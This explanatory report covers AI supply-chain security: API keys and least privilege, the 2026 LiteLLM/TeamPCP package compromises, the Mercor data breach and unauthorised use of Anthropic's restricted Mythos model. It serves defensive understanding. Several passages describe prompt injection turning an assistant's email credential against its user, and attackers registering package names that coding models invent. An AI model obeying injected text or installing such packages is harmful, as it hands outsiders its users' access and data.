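# AI Supply-Chain and Information-Security Risks: Data Leakage, Unauthorised Access and Third-Party Models

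## Information security and the parts of an AI system

Information security means protecting information, and the machines that hold it, from people who have no right to read it, change it or cut off access to it. The task is larger for an organisation that builds or uses AI, because it rarely makes the whole system itself. It might rent a model from one company, store documents with another, and build on software and datasets that strangers publish. Each of these outside components is a dependency, something the system needs to work, and an attacker who cannot get into the organisation directly may get in through one of them.

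The 2025 Shai-Hulud campaign was what security engineers call a supply-chain attack. The attackers took over a handful of widely used packages in a public registry of reusable code, and routine updates then spread the damage to as many as 25,000 projects. Melina Beykou gives that figure in *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary for RUSI, the London defence think tank. Definitions of the AI supply chain vary a good deal. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, includes raw materials and manufacturing capacity. For leaks and break-ins, the parts that matter are those that handle data or credentials, which mostly excludes chips and minerals.

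The U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* divides information security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. It defines confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability as timely and reliable access to information. A company chatbot fails on confidentiality if one employee's question about a medical claim appears in a log that the whole office can open. A fraud detector loses integrity if someone slips false entries into its training data, even though every machine still runs. A company loses availability when a thief uses up its monthly allowance with a model provider and the company's own requests start to fail.

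The same title, which governs federal agencies, defines an "incident" to include a violation of an organisation's own security policy. Under that definition, an employee who breaks that policy by pasting customer records into a chatbot has caused an incident, even if nobody steals them.

### Credentials and permissions

A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that proves to a system who or what is asking for access. People mostly use passwords, while programs use API keys. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program can send to another. An API key is a string of characters sent with each request so that the company running the service knows whose request it is and whom to charge. Unless the owner adds further restrictions, anyone who copies the key can use it. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* warns that this can lead to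 lost data, unexpected charges, an exhausted quota and interrupted service.

A programmer who writes an API key into the source code may share it along with the code. OpenAI and Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* both recommend storing the key in an environment variable instead. An environment variable is a setting given to a running program, so the code needs to contain only the variable's name. However, MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists this practice as a weakness when the key is unencrypted. According to MITRE's *CWE-526*, other processes, including dependencies that don't need the variables, can read them, and their contents can end up in log files.

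The two pieces of advice concern different threats. An environment variable keeps the key out of shared code but does not protect it from hostile code inside the running program. OpenAI also suggests using a separate key-management service or, for some systems, replacing the long-lived key with a token that soon expires. The program receives this token after proving its identity through a provider that OpenAI trusts. Hostile code could still steal the token, but an attacker would have little time to use it.

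Checking a credential is authentication, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. NIST defines authorisation separately, as the right or permission to access a system resource. A stolen key passes authentication because the key is genuine, and the thief can then do whatever the owner had authorised the key to do.

Under the rule of least privilege, a person, program or supplier gets only the access its task needs. NIST's glossary entry *least privilege* extends the rule to "processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase from 2015 that describes today's AI assistants fairly well. OpenAI lets customers restrict an API key's permissions, set an expiry date for it, and reject requests from unlisted network addresses even when the key is valid. OpenAI's *Production best practices* adds that an application should have its own service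 account, which is an identity for a program, instead of using a developer's key. Spending limits also help, but a limit that cuts off a thief can cut off legitimate requests too. A spending alert without a limit doesn't block any requests.

### One request through an AI product

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company asks its claims assistant whether a policy covers a burst pipe. The clerk has logged in with a password and perhaps a code from a phone, and the browser now holds a session token, a temporary credential used in their place. The browser sends the question and the token to the application, which may be the insurer's own or rented from a software vendor. Whoever runs the application now has the question, the clerk's identity and the earlier conversation. The API key for the model stays on the application's server. OpenAI tells developers never to put it in a browser or mobile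 app, where a malicious user could take it.

The application next looks for documents relevant to the question, here the policy and the letters about the claim. It often searches a store of text fragments and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let a computer compare passages by meaning. The insurer or another supplier hosts this store, and the application opens it with a database password or a second API key. That credential commonly belongs to the application, not the clerk, so the store will return anything the application is allowed to read. Unless the developers add a check on the clerk's permissions, the answer can draw on files that the clerk is not allowed to open. The fragments may also remain after the originals are deleted. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* observes that retention schedules written for document systems often omit text fragments, cached prompts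 and embeddings.

A software library then combines the question, the documents and the developers' instructions into one prompt, in the format that the model's provider expects. Because the library runs inside the application, it needs no login of its own and can usually read the application's environment variables, including keys. Its authors receive none of the data unless their code sends it to them.

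The prompt next goes from the insurer to a model host, also called an inference provider, which is a company that runs models for customers. The host checks the application's API key, charges the account, and ordinarily holds the whole prompt in readable form while the model processes it. Some hosts run models they developed themselves, while others run another developer's model and may use a cloud company's hardware. The model itself has no credential. Its weights do not change when it answers, so the prompt leaves a trace in them only if someone later trains the model on it.

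An assistant that can also take actions, such as sending email, needs a further credential, in this case for the mailbox. Prompt injection, which is placing text where a model will read it and take it as an instruction, can then let an outsider use that credential without stealing it.

Copies of the prompt and output remain after the clerk has read the answer. The application and the host may both log them to trace faults and abuse, and the insurer may forward its logs to a monitoring company using another key. One engineer's login at that company can give access to thousands of conversations. An analytics supplier also collects data from the clerk's browser, such as an email address, a rough location and the buttons clicked. The token used to send this data is often visible to anyone, since it can only add data. The logins that allow the insurer's and supplier's staff to read the data need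 far more protection.

One question about a pipe can therefore reach seven organisations: the insurer, the software vendor, the document store, the model host, the cloud company, the monitoring company and the analytics supplier. The insurer may have contracts with only one or two of the others. According to Beykou, buyers of AI products have little or no view of what the products are built on, including the services that host and update the model.

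### The making of a model

AI models also depend on outside suppliers. Developers collect training data from the web, buy it, or hire firms whose workers write and grade examples. These firms hold the raw data, and their staff access it with ordinary logins and storage keys. Training code, much of it from public libraries, then turns the data into model weights, usually on large clusters of machines controlled through a cloud credential. In 2022 an attacker compromised test versions of PyTorch, one of the most widely used of those libraries, through "dependency confusion", which involves publishing a package under the same name as an expected one so that installation tools fetch the wrong copy. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* cites the case as a warning to AI developers.

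The weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and they are stored as files. Anyone with a copy can run the model. A company can cancel a stolen API key within minutes but has no comparable way to disable stolen weights.

Many developers deliberately publish their models' weights on a hub. The best-known hub, Hugging Face, hosted more than 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to Beykou. Publishers need an access token to upload a model, but downloading a public one often requires no credential. Another organisation can then fine-tune the model (train it further) on its own material, such as old support tickets, and publish the result for others to build on. Later models inherit faults from earlier ones, and can also inherit any private text the earlier models memorised.

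### Two positions on what AI changes

Most of these steps would also appear in a description of any online business, and some therefore argue that AI risk is mostly ordinary information security, which needs known controls applied properly. IBM is the most prominent proponent of this view. Its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) recommends that organisations classify their data, control access to it, encrypt it and manage their keys, and concedes that these measures "aren't unique to securing AI". A year later, IBM's researchers blamed "basic enforcement gaps that don't even require attacker sophistication", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks*. On this view, an attacker doesn't need to manipulate a model if the server next to it lacks a proper login. IBM sells identity and encryption products, as Emerging Europe notes, so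 it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis.

The other position is that some weaknesses lie in the models themselves and need new controls. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues this for prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. Programmers can stop SQL injection by keeping a database's commands separate from its data, but a language model does not inherently distinguish the two. The NCSC's David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports his warning that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

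Beykou comes to a similar view from the buyer's side. AI components are becoming easier to reuse and harder to inspect, so the inventory of parts that governments promoted as a remedy for ordinary software works less well. An inventory can list a model's weights, but a reviewer cannot check billions of numbers for hidden behaviour the way they would read code. Deletion is also harder, because a model that has memorised a customer's record can retain it after the record is erased from the database.

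The positions are closer than they look. The Infosecurity Magazine article on supply chains warns that models retain what they learn, but also says that leaked secrets and weak access controls matter as much as ever. The NCSC proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority. The obvious precaution is to give it very little authority, which is again least privilege. The two camps disagree about how much risk remains once an organisation has applied the known controls well. A case supports IBM's position if an expiry date or a narrower permission would have made a stolen key useless, and the NCSC's if the harm would have followed anyway.

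### How often AI systems figure in breaches

The most quoted figures come from the annual breach study conducted by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, and sponsored by IBM. The 2025 edition was the first to include questions about the security of AI systems.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Breached organisations studied | 600 | 602 |
| Period of the breaches | March 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
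| Reported an incident involving an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Reported an incident involving unapproved AI tools | 20% | 43% |
| Had no finished AI governance policy | 63% | 68% |

The 13 per cent is a share of organisations that had already suffered a breach, though IBM (2025) announced it as a share of "organizations". It therefore does not measure how often AI systems fail in businesses generally. It amounts to 78 organisations, and all but two or three of them lacked the controls. A further 8 per cent did not know whether an AI system had been involved.

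Ponemon also did not draw the sample at random. Its researchers used their judgement to choose which organisations to recruit, interviewed people who knew about each breach (3,470 interviews for the 2025 edition), and left out very small and very large breaches. The 2025 report states that margins of error cannot be applied to its data, that nobody tested whether the organisations that declined to take part were different, and that the sample probably leans towards firms with mature security programmes. The rise from 13 to 21 per cent may be real, but it does not show a change within the same firms, because each edition recruits a new set of organisations.

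The figures of 97 and 92 per cent are weaker evidence of cause than they seem, because many organisations with no AI incident also lacked access controls. Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026) describes the missing controls as role-based access (permissions tied to a person's job), multifactor authentication (which requires more than a password) and similar measures. Only 40 per cent of the whole 2026 sample applied access controls to AI models and data. If the two questions measured the same thing, about half of the organisations without an AI incident lacked the controls. The gap between 92 per cent and roughly 50 is still large and fits the first position, but a survey of this design cannot show that the missing controls let the attackers in.

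IBM (2026) found that the most common causes of AI incidents were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27 per cent) and cloud misconfigurations (27 per cent). Both lie in the systems around the model, whereas the most expensive incidents were attacks on the model itself. Model inversion, in which an attacker extracts training data from a model, cost $6.07 million on average and prompt injection cost $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for breaches of all kinds. The averages for these two attacks are based on few cases, because only about 126 organisations in the 2026 sample had AI incidents and any type less common than the top two can have affected no more than about 34 of them. Victims may also struggle to recognise model inversion, since an attacker can carry it out through queries that look like normal use.

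In the 2025 edition, about three-quarters of the organisations with an AI incident traced it to AI that they had not trained themselves: 29 per cent to a vendor's online service, 19 per cent to a vendor's product on their own premises and 26 per cent to open-source models or applications. IBM's 2026 study classed one in four malicious breaches as "AI-enabled", a widely repeated figure that refers to attackers' use of AI, most often for deepfakes and impersonation. It does not measure how often AI systems are the target.

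Counting leaked credentials avoids some of the problems with interviews. GitGuardian, which scans code for exposed secrets and sells tools to find them, reported 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81 per cent more than in 2024. Public code contributions grew by only about 43 per cent that year, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), so the growth of software alone does not account for the increase. The total does not show how many of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian found them, or how many a thief had found first.

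## A poisoned software package: LiteLLM, March 2026

Each company that sells access to AI models has its own request format and issues its own API keys. LiteLLM, a free software library from BerriAI, lets developers write requests in one format and translates them for each model. It connects to more than 100 model services, according to Techzine's *TeamPCP vergiftigt Python-libraries via supply chain-aanval*, and had more than 95 million monthly downloads, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. Some developers build it into their applications, while others run it as a proxy, a separate server through which all of an organisation's model requests pass.

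This gateway needs a working key for each service it forwards requests to, so a company that uses six services will usually give it six keys. Like other libraries, it can often read environment variables too, as Sonatype researchers point out in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). An attacker who gets code into the library can therefore collect keys to many services without breaking into any of them. An ordinary bug could also expose the keys. In an incident that LiteLLM (2026) dated to 18 March, the software wrote keys to its logs in plain text when customers used a certain kind of custom filter.

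Six days later, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials. The attackers did not tamper with any model or use prompt injection.

### From a security scanner to a publishing token

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free scanner that developers run to find known weaknesses in their software. According to its maker, Aqua Security, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, in late February 2026 and stole a privileged access token. Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days, but it did not revoke all the old ones at once. The company later explained that an attacker with a token that still worked could have used it to read the new credentials.

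On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also altered an add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build service. Developers often choose a version of such an add-on by its tag, a label that the project can move from one piece of code to another. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags, so build systems that had requested the same version for years began running the attackers' code. The malware collected secrets before letting the real scan run, so the results looked normal. Aqua contained the attack that evening, but on 22 March the attackers returned and published more malicious copies of Trivy, along with some of Aqua's private code.

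The malware contained the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group. Aqua said this could be a false flag but considered the attribution plausible, and the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) later attributed both the Trivy and LiteLLM compromises to the group.

LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish its software. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and technology chief, blames three features of that pipeline: every step shared one environment, long-lived publishing credentials were stored in environment variables, and the scanning step did not specify a fixed version of Trivy. The scanner did not need the publishing token but could read it, which is the danger MITRE describes in its entry on environment variables. Under least privilege, the scan would have run in a separate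 environment without the token, and a malicious Trivy could not have published anything from there. LiteLLM has since separated the steps.

The exact route is less certain than most accounts of the attack suggest. Boost Security, a firm that specialises in build pipelines, inspected a sample of LiteLLM's build logs from 19 to 24 March and found only the clean Trivy 0.69.3. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* concludes that if Trivy was the source, a developer's machine or some other build job probably fetched the malicious version from elsewhere. The route affects the remedy, because separating the pipeline's steps would not protect a token on a developer's laptop. Boost also counted more than 230 secrets that the scanning job could access. Its list includes a few ordinary settings, such as the names of cloud regions, but also database passwords and keys for dozens of model services.

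### Two malicious versions

PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the public registry from which installation tools download Python code. LWN reports that the attackers used the publishing credentials of Dholakia's account to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Version 1.82.7 stole credentials only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, while 1.82.8 stole them whenever any Python program started on the machine, whether or not it used LiteLLM.

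Both versions gathered passwords, cloud credentials, API keys, server login keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then encrypted the data and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that they also tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster and left behind a program that checked for further instructions. Deleting the package therefore did not end the intrusion, and the attackers could still use the stolen credentials until the owner replaced them.

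The malware was discovered partly by luck. A machine at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, crashed after a plug-in for the code editor Cursor installed LiteLLM as a dependency. A mistake in the malware made it keep starting new copies of itself until the machine ran out of capacity. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recounts how one of the company's engineers noticed the problem and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to help trace it. Without the mistake, the malware might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

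Someone posted a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48. An hour later the attackers, who by then controlled Dholakia's GitHub account, closed it. The page was also flooded with comments from stolen accounts, such as "Thanks, that helped!" Boost Security classed 293 of the 334 comments as noise of this kind. The attackers then made 70 of BerriAI's private code repositories public in just over three minutes.

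The malicious code was not in LiteLLM's GitHub repository, so reading the source there that morning would not have revealed it. PyPI distributes finished packages, which developers upload separately from the code on GitHub, and the attackers uploaded their two versions directly to PyPI. Comparing the packages with the GitHub code would have exposed the difference, as would checking GitHub's list of releases, which included neither version. LiteLLM later compared its earlier PyPI releases with the code on GitHub and found them clean.

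The company also distributes its proxy as a Docker image, a bundle that contains a program and everything it needs to run. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that users of the official image were not affected because its build specified exact versions of its dependencies and did not use the malicious PyPI packages. Docker itself gave no protection, since a company that built its own image that day and installed the latest LiteLLM could have included the malware.

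### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM estimated that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, and many news reports repeated that figure. But according to PyPI's *Incident Report*, the first report of malware came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI's quarantine stopped further downloads 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. If PyPI counted from the first upload, the quarantine came at about 13:11 UTC.

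PyPI's figure is more credible because it comes from the organisation that imposed the quarantine and fits the timing of the public warning at 11:48, about ten minutes before PyPI's first report. LiteLLM's estimate would mean that PyPI acted almost half an hour before that warning. A company that relied on LiteLLM's 40-minute figure could have wrongly cleared a machine that installed the package at noon. LiteLLM was more cautious in its advice, telling anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 UTC to check.

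PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in 152 minutes, or about 780 a minute. That is about 46 per cent of LiteLLM's normal rate of roughly 1,700 installs a minute, based on 15 to 20 million a week. PyPI therefore estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of installs were unpinned, meaning that they did not specify an exact version and received the newest. The calculation assumes that traffic that day was close to the weekly average, which may not hold for a Tuesday around midday in Europe.

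FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in PyPI's public logs over 46 minutes. This total is compatible with PyPI's if it covers only the first part of the attack. The rate was higher, at about 1,020 a minute, so the unpinned share may have been nearer 60 per cent, or normal traffic at that hour may have been heavier than average.

Neither total is a count of victims, because one automated build system can download the same package many times in a day, and version 1.82.7 did nothing on machines that never loaded the proxy. Many of the people affected may not have known that they used LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on it directly, of which 88 per cent would have accepted a malicious version. An up-to-date bill of materials, a list of a system's components, would have helped users of these packages find out that they relied on LiteLLM.

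In August the security firm CloudSEK linked about 434,000 files, which it believed the attackers had captured, to more than 2,500 organisations. CloudSEK got the files from confidential sources and described the result as potential exposure rather than a number of victims, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026). Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, linked its own breach to LiteLLM. The FBI warned in July that criminals associated with TeamPCP would probably use the stolen credentials long after the original thefts. Keys for paid models can also be resold.

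On 27 March, three days after the LiteLLM attack, TeamPCP used the same approach to publish two malicious versions of Telnyx, a library for adding phone calls and messages to software. PyPI attributes this compromise, like LiteLLM's, to a token exposed through Trivy. The malicious versions stayed available for 3 hours 42 minutes, over an hour longer than LiteLLM's, even though PyPI's system automatically quarantined them once enough trusted researchers had reported them.

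### Controls for the people who install packages

A lock file lists the exact version of every package an application needs, including the dependencies of its dependencies. It should also record each package's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so that the installation tool rejects any file with a different fingerprint. Version numbers alone give weaker protection, as Trivy's users found when attackers moved its version tags to different code. Aqua and the FBI both recommend the equivalent precaution for GitHub add-ons, which is to specify the code's fingerprint.

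A lock file made before 24 March would have stopped this attack, unless someone regenerated it while the malicious versions were available. The new file would then have recorded the malicious package with a valid hash. Lock files also protect only the application that uses them. FutureSearch points out that if a developer publishes a library that accepts any recent version of LiteLLM, the developer's lock file does not protect people who install that library.

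The main drawback is that someone has to keep the file up to date. After the attack, LiteLLM advised customers to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer release. The advice was sensible at the time, but 1.82.6 turned out to contain a SQL injection flaw in the code that checks API keys. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.83.7. A customer who followed the advice and then forgot to update would have avoided the malware but would still be running a vulnerable version.

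A dependency cooldown makes the installation tool ignore any package published in the past few days, which gives researchers time to find malware before most people install it. PyPI uses three days as its example and the FBI suggests seven. Either would have been long enough to block the malicious versions of LiteLLM and Telnyx, which were available for less than four hours. Aqua's commercial products escaped the Trivy attack partly because the company reviews each open-source release before adopting it, which creates a similar delay.

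Cooldowns also delay security patches, and attackers can study a patch to learn how to exploit the flaw it fixes. LiteLLM argues that AI agents help attackers do this faster, and it has announced a private registry that will give organisations fixes for the worst flaws before it publishes them. PyPI's answer is to combine a cooldown with a scanner for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools that update dependencies automatically, exempt security updates from cooldowns by default. The exemption seems reasonable, though it relies on the tool correctly identifying security updates.

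Cooldowns also work only if somebody examines new releases during the wait. Researchers scan PyPI for malware without installing every package, but LiteLLM's malware was discovered because it crashed the machine of someone who had installed it. If nearly everyone waited three days, fewer crashes like this would expose malware in the first hours, and some malware might remain undetected when the cooldown ended.

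### Controls for the people who publish them

PyPI has required two-factor authentication for publishers since the start of 2024, but this did not protect LiteLLM, because a stolen upload token works without the second factor. PyPI's alternative is Trusted Publishers. A project registers an automated workflow, such as one on GitHub, and PyPI gives that workflow a short-lived token each time it publishes a release, so there is no long-lived token for malware to steal.

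FutureSearch says this measure "would have prevented" the attack, and Mozilla.ai, which offers a competing gateway, writes in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) that it removes this line of attack entirely. They are very likely right about the March uploads, because the attackers would have needed control of LiteLLM's publishing workflow, which is harder to get than a copy of a token.

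Trusted Publishers is free, but PyPI supports it only on GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState. LiteLLM ran its pipeline on CircleCI, so it had to move its publishing step to GitHub. Users cannot adopt the measure for a supplier and can only check whether the supplier has done so.

Trusted Publishers also lets a project attach attestations to its packages. An attestation is a signed statement of which workflow built a package and from which source code. LiteLLM had not yet adopted Trusted Publishers in March, so a missing attestation would not have looked unusual. If it had been publishing attestations, users who checked for them could have rejected versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which came from outside its normal release process. Attestations are free to publish, but they protect only users who check them, and checking takes some setup.

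After the attack, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers and began to sign its Docker images. Attackers compromised it again on 21 October 2026. LiteLLM acknowledged that its own release pipeline had "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub login tokens to both submit and approve the malicious release. PyPI had recommended human approval as an extra safeguard, but an approval given with a stolen login looks the same as a real one. The malware again took cloud credentials and keys for AI services (Socket, *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised*, 2026), and this time it also reached the official Docker images.

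The signature on version 1.107.0 correctly identified the pipeline that built it, but could not show that the people directing the pipeline were authorised to do so. MITRE lists this kind of pipeline misuse among TeamPCP's known methods, though neither LiteLLM nor Arghire names the group responsible for the October attack. Short-lived tokens and attestations protect against an attacker who publishes from outside the pipeline, but much less against one who controls it. A lock file created before the release would also have protected users in October, because every previous version was safe. So would a three-day cooldown on new releases, because LiteLLM withdrew the release the same day.

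### A false Mistral release and invented package names

In May 2026 TeamPCP published version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the package that Python programs use to reach models from the French company Mistral AI. Mistral had never released that version. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that when a program on a Linux machine loaded the package, the package downloaded a second file and ran it in the background. The file's name imitated transformers, a Hugging Face library that is common on machines used for AI work, so an administrator might have overlooked it. The second file stole cloud credentials, API keys and GitHub tokens. On machines in certain regions, it also had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file.

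The package was part of a wider campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which placed malicious versions of more than 170 packages in npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. LiteLLM connects to Mistral's models but was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service instead of using the mistralai package. Leaving out a dependency is also a control, but it means writing and maintaining the replacement code.

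Attackers can also exploit coding models, which sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. If a model repeatedly invents the same name, an attacker can register it on PyPI, upload malware and wait for a developer or an AI agent to follow the recommendation. The method resembles the older trick of registering misspellings of popular package names. PyPI reports that most of its malware arrives in new packages, many of them of this kind, and that users create 700 to 800 new projects there every day.

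The controls that suited LiteLLM are less useful here because no earlier, genuine version exists to return to. A lock file would record the attacker's package, and an attestation would correctly identify the attacker's own workflow. A cooldown helps only while the package is new. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends that companies install production software only from a private copy of the registry limited to packages they have approved. An invented name would then produce an error unless someone had approved it by mistake. However, developers and any coding agents they use then have to wait for approval whenever they need a new package.

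## Suppliers to AI companies: Mercor, Mixpanel and access to Claude Mythos Preview

Mercor, one of the companies that the malicious LiteLLM packages reached, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to write and grade the examples that AI developers use to train models. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025. A developer that had never installed LiteLLM could still lose data in the attack if Mercor held it.

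### The Mercor breach

Mercor confirmed on 31 March 2026 that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) lists it as the first victim to come forward officially. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Two days after the confirmation, Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reported that the breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data.

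Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. ComplianceHub, an unsigned site that misdates the LiteLLM attack, lists the allegedly stolen data as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly 3 terabytes of stored files, including video interviews and passports. The Record reported that the gang claimed only hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor had not validated the larger figure in early April, and it gave no total when it finished its investigation in June.

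Mercor admitted in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contractors dated 25 June, that an intruder had downloaded data and had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March. (The company also called LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", perhaps confusing it with Trivy.) Nearly all of this access came after PyPI withdrew the malicious packages on 24 March. The intruder presumably used credentials stolen on the first day, or the program that the malware left behind. Removing that program and replacing every exposed credential on 24 or 25 March might have shortened the intrusion by several days. Mercor says it now audits all its outside dependencies and replaces its credentials regularly.

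Mercor (2026) announced the end of the investigation on the same day as the letter. It said that it had no evidence of fraud and that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, but it did not say how many. One of the lawsuits against the company proposes a class of more than 40,000 people, which is less than 1 per cent of five million, so the subset could still include tens of thousands of people.

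Mercor also said the breach had a very limited effect on customers' information, because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. Meta paused its work with Mercor soon after the breach and has since ended it, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. That is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months, unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab. OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while it checked whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. A spokesperson said the breach did not affect OpenAI's users, Benzinga reported, citing WIRED.

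### Training methods and identity records

A developer that orders training examples gives the supplier the tasks, some examples of good answers and the rules for grading responses. A competitor who read this material could learn which abilities the developer was trying to improve and how it measured progress, without paying for the experiments behind those choices. The finished examples are also valuable, since anyone who has them can train another model on them.

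According to the lawsuits, Mercor also held contractors' Social Security numbers, identity documents, recorded interviews and facial biometric data. These are harder to replace than a stolen password, since people can rarely get a new Social Security number and cannot change their face. A thief could also use a passport scan and a long video of someone talking to help impersonate them in a remote job interview. Anthropic has told investors that people might seek jobs there under false identities to reach its data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Nobody has shown that Mercor's records were used this way, but a supplier's personnel files could plausibly help an attacker get into the companies it supplies.

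Contractors filed five lawsuits in the first week of April and at least seven by 23 April, according to ComplianceHub and PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiff in one California case alleges that Mercor did not use multifactor authentication, encrypt sensitive data, limit who could read it or watch for suspicious activity. If Mercor lacked the last two controls, an intruder with a stolen credential could have read a great deal of data with little chance of being noticed.

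The plaintiffs in a Texas case also sued BerriAI, which makes LiteLLM, and Delve, a firm that helped BerriAI obtain two common security certifications. They allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports. Mercor was not a Delve customer. If the allegation is true, companies that chose LiteLLM partly for its certifications had less assurance than they thought. However, an honest audit might still have missed the publishing token in LiteLLM's build pipeline.

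The same plaintiffs say that Mercor made contractors run software that took screenshots at random while they worked, and that the screenshots captured other companies' source code as well as banking and medical details. A breach of those images could harm people who had never heard of Mercor. Collecting fewer screenshots or deleting them sooner would have been the simplest protection.

Mercor disputes what it calls "speculative claims" and says it complies with the law. There appears to be no public ruling or settlement as of early December 2026. ComplianceHub cites a survey of settlements from 2018 to 2021 in which typical payouts were $1 to $5 per class member. At that rate, 40,000 people would receive $40,000 to $200,000 in total, although the sensitivity of these records could make the total much higher. Losing Meta as a customer probably cost Mercor more than such a settlement would.

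### A restricted model and a contractor's access

Keeping the work on the customer's own platform, as many of Mercor's customers do, reduces the data a supplier can lose. But the supplier's workers then need logins to the customer's systems, and those logins can be misused. Contractor access of roughly this kind reportedly let outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had decided not to release to the public.

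Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but restricted access because the model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Eleven outside launch partners, including Microsoft and Apple, and about 40 other organisations received access for defensive work. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, and the group also gave it screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

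Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", but did not confirm that the access took place. It said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or beyond that vendor's environment.

Everything known about how the group gained access comes from Bloomberg's source, whose account Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes at length. The source had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them for that purpose. The group then used the naming pattern of earlier models to work out where the new one was hosted. The source said the Mercor breach had revealed some details of that pattern, and also claimed that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

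Knowing where a model is hosted should not be enough to use it, because the server can still check whether the account has permission for that model. If the source is right, the most likely explanation is that the contractor had a genuine credential whose permissions covered models outside the assigned work. The claim about other unreleased models fits this explanation, but it would also fit a shared vendor account with wide permissions, and Anthropic has not said which it was. In either case, least privilege would have meant listing the models each evaluator could use and excluding new ones until somebody added them. This adds a little administrative work to each evaluation.

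The evidence for the link to Mercor is weaker because it depends on one anonymous person. Mercor's statement that the effect on customers was very limited does not rule it out, since a naming pattern takes up only a few lines of text and few companies would think to mention it in a breach notice. A supplier that judges a leak by its size, or by whether it contains personal data, could easily overlook such information.

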